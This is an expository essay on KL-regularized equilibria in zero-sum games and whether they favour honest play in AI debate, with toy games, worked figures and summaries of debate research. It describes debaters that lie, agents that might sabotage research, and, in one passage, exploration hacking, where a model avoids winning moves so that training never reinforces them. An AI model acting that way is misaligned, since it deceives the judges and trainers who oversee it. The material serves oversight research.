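# KL-regularized equilibria of two-player zero-sum games and honest play in AI debate

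## Zero-sum games, debate and what honest equilibrium play means

In a KL-regularized equilibrium, or anchored equilibrium, each player is penalized for departing from a fixed reference policy, and neither can improve its payoff, net of the penalty, by changing only its own policy. The same penalty could keep two AI debaters close to a mostly honest reference policy. Whether that would favour the truth depends first on how the debaters would play without the penalty, which is a question for ordinary game theory.

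In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. If each player has finitely many actions, a payoff matrix describes the whole game. Player A picks a row, player B picks a column, and the entry where they meet is A's payoff, while B's payoff is its negative. For example, suppose both players secretly choose heads or tails. A wins 3 if both choose heads, wins 1 if both choose tails, and loses 1 if the choices differ.

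| A's payoff | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | 3 | −1 |
| A plays tails | −1 | 1 |

If either player always chooses the same side, the opponent can learn to exploit it. Both do better with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If A plays heads a third of the time, A averages ⅓·3 − ⅔·1 = ⅓ against heads and −⅓ + ⅔ = ⅓ against tails, so A secures an average of ⅓ per round whatever B does. B can hold A to the same average by also playing heads a third of the time, so ⅓ is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if both players can mix, meaning that the highest average A can guarantee equals the lowest average to which B can hold A.

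A best reply is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If B tosses a fair coin, heads earns A (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and tails earns (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, so A's best reply is heads every time. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players playing heads a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium, because each then averages the same payoff from heads as from tails (⅓ for A, −⅓ for B). Some zero-sum games have several Nash equilibria, but all of them give the same value, and pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

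Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. When both players toss fair coins, A averages (3 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = ½. A could raise that average to 1 by always playing heads, and B could cut it to 0 by always playing tails, so the exploitability is ½ + ½ = 1.

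The charge in an anchored game uses a different yardstick, the KL divergence, which compares a policy π with a reference policy μ and ignores payoffs entirely:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a)), summed over the actions a.

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. A policy that lies half the time has a divergence of 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats from a reference that lies one time in ten. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37 nats, so the divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. It becomes infinite if π ever takes an action that μ plays with zero probability (an action outside the support of μ). If the reference never lies, a policy that lies even one time in a million therefore has infinite divergence from it.

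### Debate as a zero-sum game

AI systems may eventually give answers that people cannot check directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training such systems on a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who won. Each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning. After training, the developer can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

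Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never surveys every destination. Each debater looks for the other's weakest point, and together they pick out the one line of argument that decides the answer.

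All of this depends on the hypothesis of Irving, Christiano and Amodei that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither debater has to lie in this game, unlike in a competitive debate, where each speaker must defend an assigned side.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only four or six pixels of each image, while the debaters saw all of it and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One debater was honest and the other lied. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false label in advance. With four pixels, the honest debater won 85.2% of the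 time under that rule and 59.7% without it. The liar won more often on certain digits, since a 4 was easy to pass off as a 9 and a 5 as an 8.

The liar in that experiment could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one. Debate is weaker when the judge cannot check what the debaters say. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that if two opposed debaters send messages that don't directly affect their own payoffs, a judge who makes the best possible use of those messages has exactly the same risk of error as before the debate. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Each side will say whatever persuades, so a sensible judge ignores both. Honest debate therefore needs something a liar cannot fake, or at least a judge who reacts differently to true and false arguments.

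### The honesty and efficiency requirements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, drafted one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Their argument relies mainly on debate training, and they set two requirements for the debate game.

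Both debaters must be honest, meaning they give correct answers, in the game's global equilibrium, so that neither could earn more by answering dishonestly. The equilibrium is between whole policies, in practice sets of model weights, and each policy covers every question the debater may face. A debater could therefore be truthful about most things and lie on the topics where the judge is gullible, as with the 4s and 9s. For that reason Buhl and colleagues ask for a bound on the fraction of wrong answers in any approximate equilibrium. They expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training, but they worry about systematic ones.

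The efficiency requirement is that the same must hold for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach the equilibrium. Irving and his co-authors had shown that with optimal play a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, but optimal play there assumes unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols whose honest strategy needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many.

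A harder obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. He divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is composite, so both know that one of the assertions is false. Neither can tell which without factoring the number, so an honest opponent who has to point to the false assertion will probably lose.

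In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a debater to locate the flaw in an opponent's argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them, and the prover must then show where a probability is wrong. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. Their theorem says that the prover answers correctly on more than a 1 − 5ε share of questions in every approximate equilibrium, where ε is a small error allowance. It assumes that the prover can answer the subclaims and that small changes in their probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator replies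 to it.

### Why training might reach the equilibrium

The hope is that good play wins debates and that training reinforces whatever wins. Irving and his co-authors pointed to Go and chess, where programs became superhuman by playing against themselves. They noted that self-play supplies its own curriculum, since each player faces an opponent of about its own strength.

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. If both players in a repeated zero-sum game keep their regret low, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this to debate, where the actions are all the sentences a debater might say. If a subroutine can find best replies to slightly noisy payoffs, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of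 actions, so the huge number of possible sentences need not rule the method out.

None of this is a guarantee. The regret result applies to the average of all strategies played during training, but a developer deploys the last one. Buhl and colleagues cite fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table, but rate this as weak evidence because debate is too large for that. They consider exploration hacking the most likely failure, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. They know of no robust way to rule it out.

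Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise the more basic objection that the regret results treat the payoff matrix as fixed and open to queries, while real debaters must learn how the judge decides from one verdict at a time. They construct a case in which two opposed debaters, each minimizing its worst-case regret, can get half of all answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. The case shows that training can miss an honest winning strategy even when one exists, but a single constructed example is little evidence of how common this is.

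### The two-answer game

We can use two toy games to separate the question of what equilibrium play looks like from whether training finds it. Both games are invented for illustration, and their figures are calculated from the stated rules, not taken from published results.

In the two-answer game, each debater either argues honestly or lies. If both do the same, each wins half the time. If one is honest and the other lies, the honest one wins with probability ½ + g, where g is the judge's margin.

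| A's chance of winning | B honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | ½ | ½ + g |
| A lies | ½ − g | ½ |

The two chances of winning add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from each makes the game strictly zero-sum and changes nobody's choices.

Against an honest opponent, honesty earns ½ and lying earns ½ − g. Against a liar, honesty earns ½ + g and lying earns ½. Honesty therefore earns g more whatever the opponent does. If g is positive, the only Nash equilibrium has both debaters honest, and the value is ½. If g is negative, because the judge finds the lie more convincing, both debaters lie in the only equilibrium. Irving and his co-authors worried about one such case, a judge who already believes a falsehood and scores arguments by whether they agree with it. If g = 0, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

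In the digit experiment, the honest win rate of 88.9% corresponds to a margin g of about 0.39, and the 59.7% win rate with four pixels and an uncommitted liar corresponds to about 0.10.

A debater who lies with probability ℓ can gain gℓ by becoming honest, so the pair's exploitability is g times the sum of their two lying rates. With g = 0.2 and both lying a tenth of the time, exploitability is 0.04, but with g = 0.01 it is only 0.02 even if both always lie. Exploitability can therefore be low even when the debaters lie often, if the judge barely tells truth from falsehood.

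A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does, as honesty is at positive g. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a full debate protocol in which honesty is dominant. For example, one debater, Alice, might defend a claim by saying that most published papers support it, and put the share at two thirds. If most do not support it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so her opponent Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and catch her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = ¼. Repeating the debate raises his chance. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would flip the majority, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that training toward dominant strategies is much more stable than training toward a Stackelberg equilibrium,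 where the right reply may depend on the opponent's strategy in complicated ways.

### The challenge game

There is no longer a dominant strategy when one debater answers and the other only decides whether to object, as a code reviewer does with a colleague's program. In this challenge game, the answerer is honest or lies, and the critic accepts the answer or challenges it. The table gives the answerer's payoffs, and the critic's payoffs are the negatives of these.

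| Answerer's payoff | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | c |
| Lie | 1 | −2 |

The answerer gains 1 from a lie the critic accepts and loses 2 from a lie the critic challenges. If the critic challenges an honest answer, the answerer gains c and the critic therefore loses c.

Let q be the probability that the critic challenges. The answerer earns cq by being honest and (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q by lying. When c = 0, honesty always earns 0, and lying earns at most 0 if q ≥ ⅓. Against an honest answerer, the critic gets 0 whether or not it challenges, so it has no incentive to change q. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the strategy pairs in which the answerer is always honest and the critic challenges with probability at least ⅓, and the value of the game is 0.

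With c = 1, there is no longer an honest equilibrium. If the answerer never lied, the critic would only lose by challenging and would stop, and then a lie would score 1 instead of 0. If the answerer always lied, the critic would always challenge, and honesty would score higher. In equilibrium, both players must therefore be indifferent between their two options. The answerer is indifferent when q = 1 − 3q, so the critic challenges 25% of the time. With ℓ now the answerer's lying rate, the critic concedes ℓ by accepting and (1 − ℓ) − 2ℓ = 1 − 3ℓ by challenging. These are equal when the answerer lies 25% of the time, and the value is 0.25. The critic accepts 75% of the lies, so almost 19% of all answers are accepted lies.

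The same steps for any positive c give a lying rate of c/(3 + c), which is about 3% at c = 0.1 and 50% at c = 3. Only the penalty for a false alarm differs between these cases; the judge's ability to recognize a lie is the same. At c = 1, an answerer who never lies is not playing an equilibrium strategy. Against the critic's 25% challenge rate, such an answerer earns 0.25, but the critic could cut that to 0 by accepting every answer, so the pair has an exploitability of 0.25.

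"Distance from honest Nash play" therefore combines two questions. Whether the game's Nash equilibrium is honest depends on the judge and the scoring, here on g and c. How far the anchored equilibrium is from that Nash equilibrium depends on the reference policy and the weight of the penalty. Moving closer to Nash play means lying less in the two-answer game with a positive margin, but in the challenge game at c = 1 it means lying more for an answerer whose reference policy lies 10% of the time.

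## What a KL penalty does to a player's reply and to the equilibrium

Suppose player A knows how B plays, and let Q(a) be the payoff that A expects from action a against that play. With a penalty for leaving the reference policy μ, A chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ·KL(π‖μ),

where the penalty strength τ is the payoff charged per nat of divergence. Without the second term, A would put all its probability on whichever action has the highest Q. The penalty changes that.

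### The penalized best reply

Imagine moving a sliver of probability from action b to action a. A's expected payoff changes by Q(a) − Q(b) per unit of probability moved, and the divergence changes by log(π(a)/μ(a)) − log(π(b)/μ(b)). At the best policy no such move can help, so for every pair of actions

Q(a) − Q(b) = τ[log(π(a)/μ(a)) − log(π(b)/μ(b))].

The quantity Q(a) − τ·log(π(a)/μ(a)) must therefore be the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) gives

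π(a) = μ(a)·exp(Q(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(b)·exp(Q(b)/τ).

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt of μ. Each action starts with its reference probability, gains weight according to how well it pays, and Z rescales the weights to add up to 1. (The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with μ as the prior.)

Z cancels in the ratio of two actions' probabilities, which gives π(a)/π(b) = μ(a)/μ(b) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/τ). Suppose the reference plays an action 10% of the time, and it earns 0.2 more than the only alternative. At τ = 0.2, the odds of 1 to 9 become e to 9, and A plays the action 23% of the time. At τ = 0.05, A plays it 86% of the time. Only the size of τ relative to the payoffs matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving τ.

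The best policy is also unique. Substituting the formula back into the objective shows that A can earn at most τ·log Z after the penalty, and that any other policy π′ falls short of this by exactly τ·KL(π′‖π).

### Quantal response equilibrium

If μ gives every action the same probability, it drops out of the formula and π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). This is the logit rule, which economists have used to model choices such as a commuter's route. The KL divergence of π from a uniform policy over n actions is log n minus the entropy of π, so the penalty equals an entropy bonus, up to a constant.

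McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought statistical choice rules of this kind into game theory. In their equilibrium, each player replies noisily to the other player's actual, noisy probabilities. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. The map from a pair of strategies to the pair of noisy replies is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some pair maps to itself. The same argument works for a non-uniform reference.

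*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea of noisy choice to the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), who wanted to explain experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People rarely get this wrong when the difference is large, and are close to guessing when it is small. Quantal response equilibrium replaces brightness or loudness with expected payoffs, so players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff.

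On this reading, players err because each one sees the payoff of every action plus a random shock and picks whichever action looks best. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain how independent shocks from an extreme-value distribution produce exactly the logit rule, with τ as the size of the shocks. But *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* (1996) shows that the equilibrium is equivalent to one in which payoffs really do vary a little and each player privately knows its own. Each player then chooses correctly and only looks random to everyone else.

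In the control-cost reading, the player makes no errors but incurs a penalty for precision. The penalty is zero for tossing a fair coin and τ·log 2, or about 0.69τ, for picking one of two actions with certainty, so the player is more precise only where the gain in payoff outweighs the added penalty. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, note that the logit rule also follows if players get utility from randomizing, in proportion to entropy. The readings predict the same action frequencies, so observing those frequencies can't show which is right.

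Both readings also hold when the reference isn't uniform. The formula is equivalent to π(a) proportional to exp((Q(a) + τ·log μ(a))/τ), which is the logit rule for a player whose actions each carry a fixed handicap of τ·log(1/μ(a)). If the reference lies 10% of the time, the handicap on lying is 2.2τ larger than the one on honesty. In the control-cost reading, the penalty is 0.105τ for a debater who is always honest and 2.3τ for one who always lies.

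### One saddle point and one equilibrium

In a zero-sum game a single expression covers both players' problems. Let x and y be the strategies of A and B, let u(x, y) be A's expected payoff, and let ν be B's reference policy. Define

S(x, y) = u(x, y) − τ·KL(x‖μ) + τ·KL(y‖ν).

A chooses x to maximize S and B chooses y to minimize it. B's penalty is added to S because B is minimizing. Each player's penalty depends only on that player's own strategy, so it doesn't affect the other's best reply. An anchored equilibrium is a saddle point of S, where A can't raise S by changing x alone and B can't lower it by changing y alone. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) write the problem in this form and note that their results cover KL penalties toward non-uniform policies as well as entropy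 bonuses.

There is only one such saddle point. If there were two, (x, y) and (x′, y′), they would differ in both players' strategies, since each opponent strategy has only one penalized best reply. Now consider the pair (x′, y).

1. Compared with the first equilibrium, A has left its best reply, so S(x′, y) is lower than S(x, y).
2. Compared with the second, B has left its best reply, so S(x′, y) is higher than S(x′, y′).
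3. The first equilibrium therefore has a higher S than the second.
4. The same argument applied to (x, y′) shows that the second has a higher S than the first, which is a contradiction.

Without penalties, a player may have several best replies. The strict inequalities then become weak and imply only that the two equilibria have equal S, as in any zero-sum game with many Nash equilibria and a single value.

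*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, proves that the equilibrium is also unique in a wider class of games, where the payoffs sum to zero after multiplying each player's by some positive constant. This class includes networks of many players, each with its own penalty strength. If even one player has no penalty, there can be several equilibria.

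The argument fails when the game isn't zero-sum, because there is no single S that one player raises and the other lowers. Goeree and his co-authors give the example of a joint project in which two people each choose high or low effort. High effort reduces a person's own payoff by 0.4 but adds 1 to each person's payoff if both choose it. If the other person chooses high effort with probability p, choosing it too raises one's expected payoff by p − 0.4. When the noise is small, there are three quantal response equilibria. In one, both people almost always choose high effort, in another they almost never do, and in the third each does about 37% of the time. The third is unstable, since a small push in either direction sends both players toward one of the other two. With enough noise, only one equilibrium remains, and in it each person chooses high effort less than half the time. Bland and Turocy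 add that general games almost always have an odd number of logit equilibria.

### From the reference to Nash play

When τ is very large, exp(Q(a)/τ) is close to 1 for every action, and both players play close to their references. As τ shrinks, payoffs matter more, and an action that earns clearly less than the best one loses nearly all its probability. McKelvey and Palfrey proved for the logit case that play approaches the set of Nash equilibria as τ goes to 0. If the game has several equilibria, the reference can affect which one the players approach.

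The coin game from the first section illustrates the path. In its only Nash equilibrium, each player plays heads a third of the time. The table gives the anchored equilibrium, calculated from the formula above, for two references that both players share.

| Penalty strength τ | Reference plays heads 50% of the time | Reference plays heads 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 10% |
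| 10 | A 52%, B 47% | A 9%, B 11% |
| 1 | A 47%, B 31% | A 9%, B 32% |
| 0.1 | A 35%, B 32% | A 31%, B 36% |
| Toward 0 | A 33%, B 33% | A 33%, B 33% |

As the penalty weakens, the two paths lead from different references to the same Nash equilibrium, but neither is a straight line. With the uniform reference, B's rate of heads falls below a third and then comes back up, while with the other reference it first rises above a third. At τ = 1, A's rate has barely moved from the 10% reference, although B's is already near its Nash value. A weaker penalty therefore doesn't bring each probability steadily closer to Nash play, and one player can be close to it while the other is far away.

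### The own-payoff effect

Even a mild penalty can change which payoffs affect a player's behavior. The 2018 primer by Goeree and his co-authors uses a version of matching pennies in which Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

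If the 10 were a 2, the game would be symmetric and both players would play heads half the time. Raising it to 10 makes heads much more attractive to Row, but Row still plays heads half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because Column's payoffs haven't changed and Row has to keep Column indifferent between heads and tails. Column adjusts instead, playing tails 90% of the time.

This doesn't hold under the logit rule. At τ = 1, solving the two logit equations gives a Row player who plays heads 89% of the time and a Column player who plays tails 69% of the time. At τ = 0.5, Row plays heads 86% of the time and Column plays tails 81% of the time. Even at τ = 0.1, when Column is within half a percentage point of its Nash mix, Row plays heads 61% of the time.

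Goeree and colleagues proved in 2005 that the effect has the same direction under any rule that gives actions with higher payoffs more probability and responds smoothly to payoffs, not only under the logit formula. Row plays heads more often the more Column does, and Column plays heads less often the more Row does, so their response curves cross once. A bigger prize for Row raises Row's curve, so at the new crossing Row plays heads more often and Column plays heads less often.

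People also play this way in laboratory experiments. When paid to play lopsided matching pennies, Row players choose the side with the big prize more than half the time. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play a range of games only once each. In every game, behavior was close to the Nash prediction under one set of payoffs and far from it after the payoffs were changed. Symmetric and lopsided matching pennies were one such pair.

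The 2018 primer describes a pricing game run by Capra and colleagues. Two firms each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sold one unit, and the more expensive one had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. A firm always gains a little by undercutting, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction is. When the fraction was 0.2, the average price was about 69. When it was 0.8, so that being undercut did little harm, the average was 121. The logit equilibrium predicted averages of 78 and 128. These predictions are some evidence for the model because the noise level came from an earlier experiment on a different game and was not tuned to fit these prices.

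Noise is only part of the explanation, however. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, explained the data on such games very well only after adding risk aversion to the quantal response model. People in a laboratory also aren't trained debaters, so these experiments are evidence about the shape of noisy play in humans, not about what an AI debater would do.

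The effect matters for debate if a debater has reasons to lie that its opponent doesn't share. In the Nash equilibrium of the challenge game with a false-alarm cost of c = 1, the answerer lies 25% of the time and the critic challenges 25% of the time. Suppose the answerer gets a private bonus of 1 whenever the critic accepts a lie, and the critic loses nothing extra. In the new Nash equilibrium, the answerer still lies 25% of the time, but the critic challenges 40% of the time. Now suppose both players are anchored with τ = 0.5, to references under which the answerer lies 10% of the time and the critic challenges 50% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the bonus raises the answerer's lying rate from 11% to 17% and the critic's challenge rate from 24% to 34%. The anchored answerer lies less than the Nash answerer with or without the bonus, but it is the only one of the two that lies more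 because of the bonus.

### What the reference leaves in and what it leaves out

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior in any game if the modeler is free to choose the distribution of the shocks. Goeree and his co-authors answered that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed shocks removes most of that freedom. In one asymmetric matching pennies game, it leaves only a sixth of all possible pairs of mixed strategies consistent with the theory.

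An anchored equilibrium has the same weakness, which comes from the choice of reference. Any strategy π that gives every action some probability is the penalized best reply if the reference μ(a) is proportional to π(a)·exp(−Q(a)/τ). For example, in the two-answer game with g = 0.2 and τ = 0.2, two debaters who lie half the time are in equilibrium if their references lie 73% of the time. So we can't use an anchored equilibrium to predict play until we have fixed the reference by other means.

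An anchored player's reply also has the same support as the reference, because the tilt multiplies each reference probability by a positive number. An action that earns δ less than the best one has probability at least μ(a)·exp(−δ/τ). If a reference makes some false statement one time in a hundred, and the statement lowers the chance of winning by 0.3 compared with the best action, then at τ = 0.1 the anchored debater still makes it, on average, at least once in about 2,000 debates.

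Economists who fit these models to experiments like this property, because people occasionally play terrible moves, and a theory that gives such a move zero probability fails as soon as one person plays it. For a debater it is a drawback, since the only way to rule out a lie at a positive τ is to use a reference that gives it zero probability. True statements can be ruled out in the same way. If the reference gives zero probability to the one rebuttal that would expose a liar, the anchored debater never uses that rebuttal, no matter how many debates it would win.

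## How much an anchored strategy can lose to a best reply

An anchored player gives up some payoff to stay near its reference, so it could usually earn more against the same opponent by ignoring the penalty. The definition of the equilibrium limits how much more. Suppose A plays π at the anchored equilibrium and considers switching to another strategy π′. Because π maximizes payoff minus penalty against B's play,

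payoff(π′) − τ·KL(π′‖μ) ≤ payoff(π) − τ·KL(π‖μ).

Moving the penalties to one side gives

payoff(π′) − payoff(π) ≤ τ·[KL(π′‖μ) − KL(π‖μ)].

KL(π‖μ) is never negative, so the bound still holds without it. If π′ always plays a single best reply a*, then KL(π′‖μ) is log(1/μ(a*)), so A can gain at most τ·log(1/μ(a*)) by switching to π′. The same holds for B with its reference ν, so the exploitability of the pair is at most τ times the sum of the two logarithms.

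*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) proves such a bound for game-playing programs anchored to a model of human play. Each player can gain at most its penalty strength times a constant by switching to a best reply.

If several replies tie for best, A can mix them in proportion to their reference probabilities, and the logarithm then depends on their total probability. So if the judge rewards a thousand wordings of one rebuttal equally, they count as a single reply with their combined probability.

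### The probability of the winning reply

At τ = 0.1, a winning reply with reference probability 1/1000 can gain up to 0.1 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.69 when payoffs span a range of 1. A reference can be honest 90% of the time and still have only a 1/1000 chance of producing the one rebuttal that wins.

The bound overstates the loss somewhat. Suppose the winning reply has reference probability p and earns δ more than every other action. If δ is small, missing the reply costs little. If δ is large, the exponential tilt raises the reply's probability so far that the player rarely misses it. With p = 1/1000, τ = 0.1 and δ = 1, the player finds the winning reply 96% of the time and loses only 0.04. The worst case lies in between, and the largest possible loss V solves

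p·V = (1 − p)·τ·exp(−V/τ − 1).

Giving the other actions different payoffs from one another can't raise V, because each contributes most to the loss when it earns exactly V + τ less than the winning reply. The table shows the values of both formulas at τ = 0.1.

| Reference probability of the winning reply | Bound on the loss | Largest actual loss | Advantage δ at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
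| 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1/10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1/100 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

A moderately strong rebuttal that the reference rarely uses is thus more costly to an anchored debater than a crushing one.

### Uniform references and the tightness of the bound

With uniform references over M actions for A and N for B, the exploitability is at most τ(log M + log N). To get exploitability down to a target ε, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, set τ = (ε/4)/(log M + log N). For a thousand actions each and a target of 0.01, that is about 0.00018. The exact anchored equilibrium would meet the target at a τ four times as large, but the smaller value leaves room for an algorithm that only approximates that equilibrium. *Approximating Nash Equilibria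 in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) also covers players who satisfy the logit equations only approximately, adding their error to the entropy term.

Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization* that the worst-case exploitability grows in proportion to τ(log M + log N), so a better general bound could improve only the constant factor. They split the worst case into two independent problems, one for each player.

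A simple game shows why the bound must include the logarithms. Suppose A's payoff is f(a) − h(b), so that neither player's choice affects which action is best for the other. Each player has one good action and 999 others that are 0.54 worse. At τ = 0.1, each player loses 0.44, so the exploitability is 0.88, while the bound is 1.38.

If the actions form a continuum, the uniform reference gives any single point zero probability, and log(1/μ) is infinite. The loss can still be finite, because points near the best one have almost the same payoff, with the difference depending on how smooth the payoffs are. Nguyen and colleagues first consider payoffs that change by at most L · r^α over a distance r, where L and α are constants. If the players' choices have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, the worst-case exploitability is at least of order τ(d₁ + d₂)/α, and at most of that order times log(L/τ). They leave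 open whether the logarithm is necessary.

For smooth payoffs, they also consider equilibria that use only a few isolated points and meet a non-degeneracy condition. The exploitability is then τ(d₁ + d₂)/2, plus a remainder of order τ². The factor of ½ arises because the payoff falls off quadratically near a smooth peak. The tilted policy is therefore approximately a bell curve around the peak, and its spread lowers the player's average payoff by τ/2 per dimension, however sharp the peak is. If each player's choice has ten dimensions, the exploitability is about 0.1 at τ = 0.01.

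The bound also loosens as games get longer. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that exploitability is at most τ·T·log(1/m), where T is the length of the game and m is the smallest probability that the reference gives any action. With ten steps, τ = 0.1 and m = 1/1000, the bound is 6.9, which is too large to be useful in a debate whose payoffs span a range of 1. In the paper's experiments on a modified rock-paper-scissors, exploitability stayed above zero under a constant penalty and approached zero when the penalty gradually shrank.

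### From exploitability to lying

Anchored debaters, like those in the first section, can lie often and still have low exploitability if the judge's margin g is small. In the two-answer game with g = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, debaters whose reference lies 10% of the time lie 9.1% of the time. Each loses 0.01 × 0.091 ≈ 0.0009 by not switching to honesty, for a total exploitability of 0.0018. This is close to zero, even though the judge and the penalty together have cut lying by less than a tenth from the reference's rate.

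To get from a loss to a lying rate, we need to know how much each lie costs. Suppose every lie earns at least g less than the best reply to the opponent's current strategy. A debater that lies with probability ℓ then loses at least gℓ, so

ℓ ≤ loss/g.

Substituting the earlier bound on the loss gives ℓ ≤ τ·log(1/μ(a*))/g. For the reference that lies 10% of the time, log(1/0.9) is 0.105. At τ = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the lying rate is at most 5.3% (the exact rate, by the formula in the next section, is 1.5%). At g = 0.01 the bound is 105%, so it doesn't restrict the lying rate.

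How much the answerer loses by lying can also depend on the opponent. If the critic loses nothing for a false alarm in the challenge game, the answerer earns 3q − 1 less by lying than by being honest, where q is the critic's challenge rate. This difference is 0.5 if the critic challenges half the time but only 0.02 if it challenges 34% of the time, so at the lower rate the answerer can lie 25 times as often for the same loss. A penalty that holds the critic near a lenient reference can therefore weaken the answerer's incentive to be honest, even if the answerer has no penalty of its own.

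When τ is small compared with g, bounding the probability of lying directly gives a much tighter result than bounding it through the loss. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that, with a uniform reference, an action that earns δ less than the best one has probability at most exp(−δ/τ). For other references, we multiply this bound by the action's reference probability divided by the best action's. At g = 0.2 and τ = 0.02, the bound through the loss allows 1% lying, while the exponential bound allows 0.0005%. The same paper proves that if every action outside the Nash equilibrium's support is strictly worse, and the smoothed equilibria approach that Nash equilibrium as τ goes to 0, then the total probability of those actions falls faster than τ.

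### From exploitability to distance from Nash play

We can also measure how far a pair of strategies is from the nearest Nash equilibrium as a distance between probabilities. It is easy to show that a pair close to an equilibrium has low exploitability, because a small change in strategy changes payoffs only slightly. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025), which studies a quantum version of these games, bounds exploitability by this distance times an explicit constant that depends on the payoffs.

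For the other direction we need an error bound, a constant κ such that distance ≤ κ × exploitability. In the two-answer game with positive g, if we measure distance by the sum of the two lying rates, κ is exactly 1/g, which is 5 at g = 0.2 and 100 at g = 0.01. It grows without limit as the judge gets worse at telling truth from falsehood. At g = 0 the distance drops to zero for every pair, because every pair is then an equilibrium.

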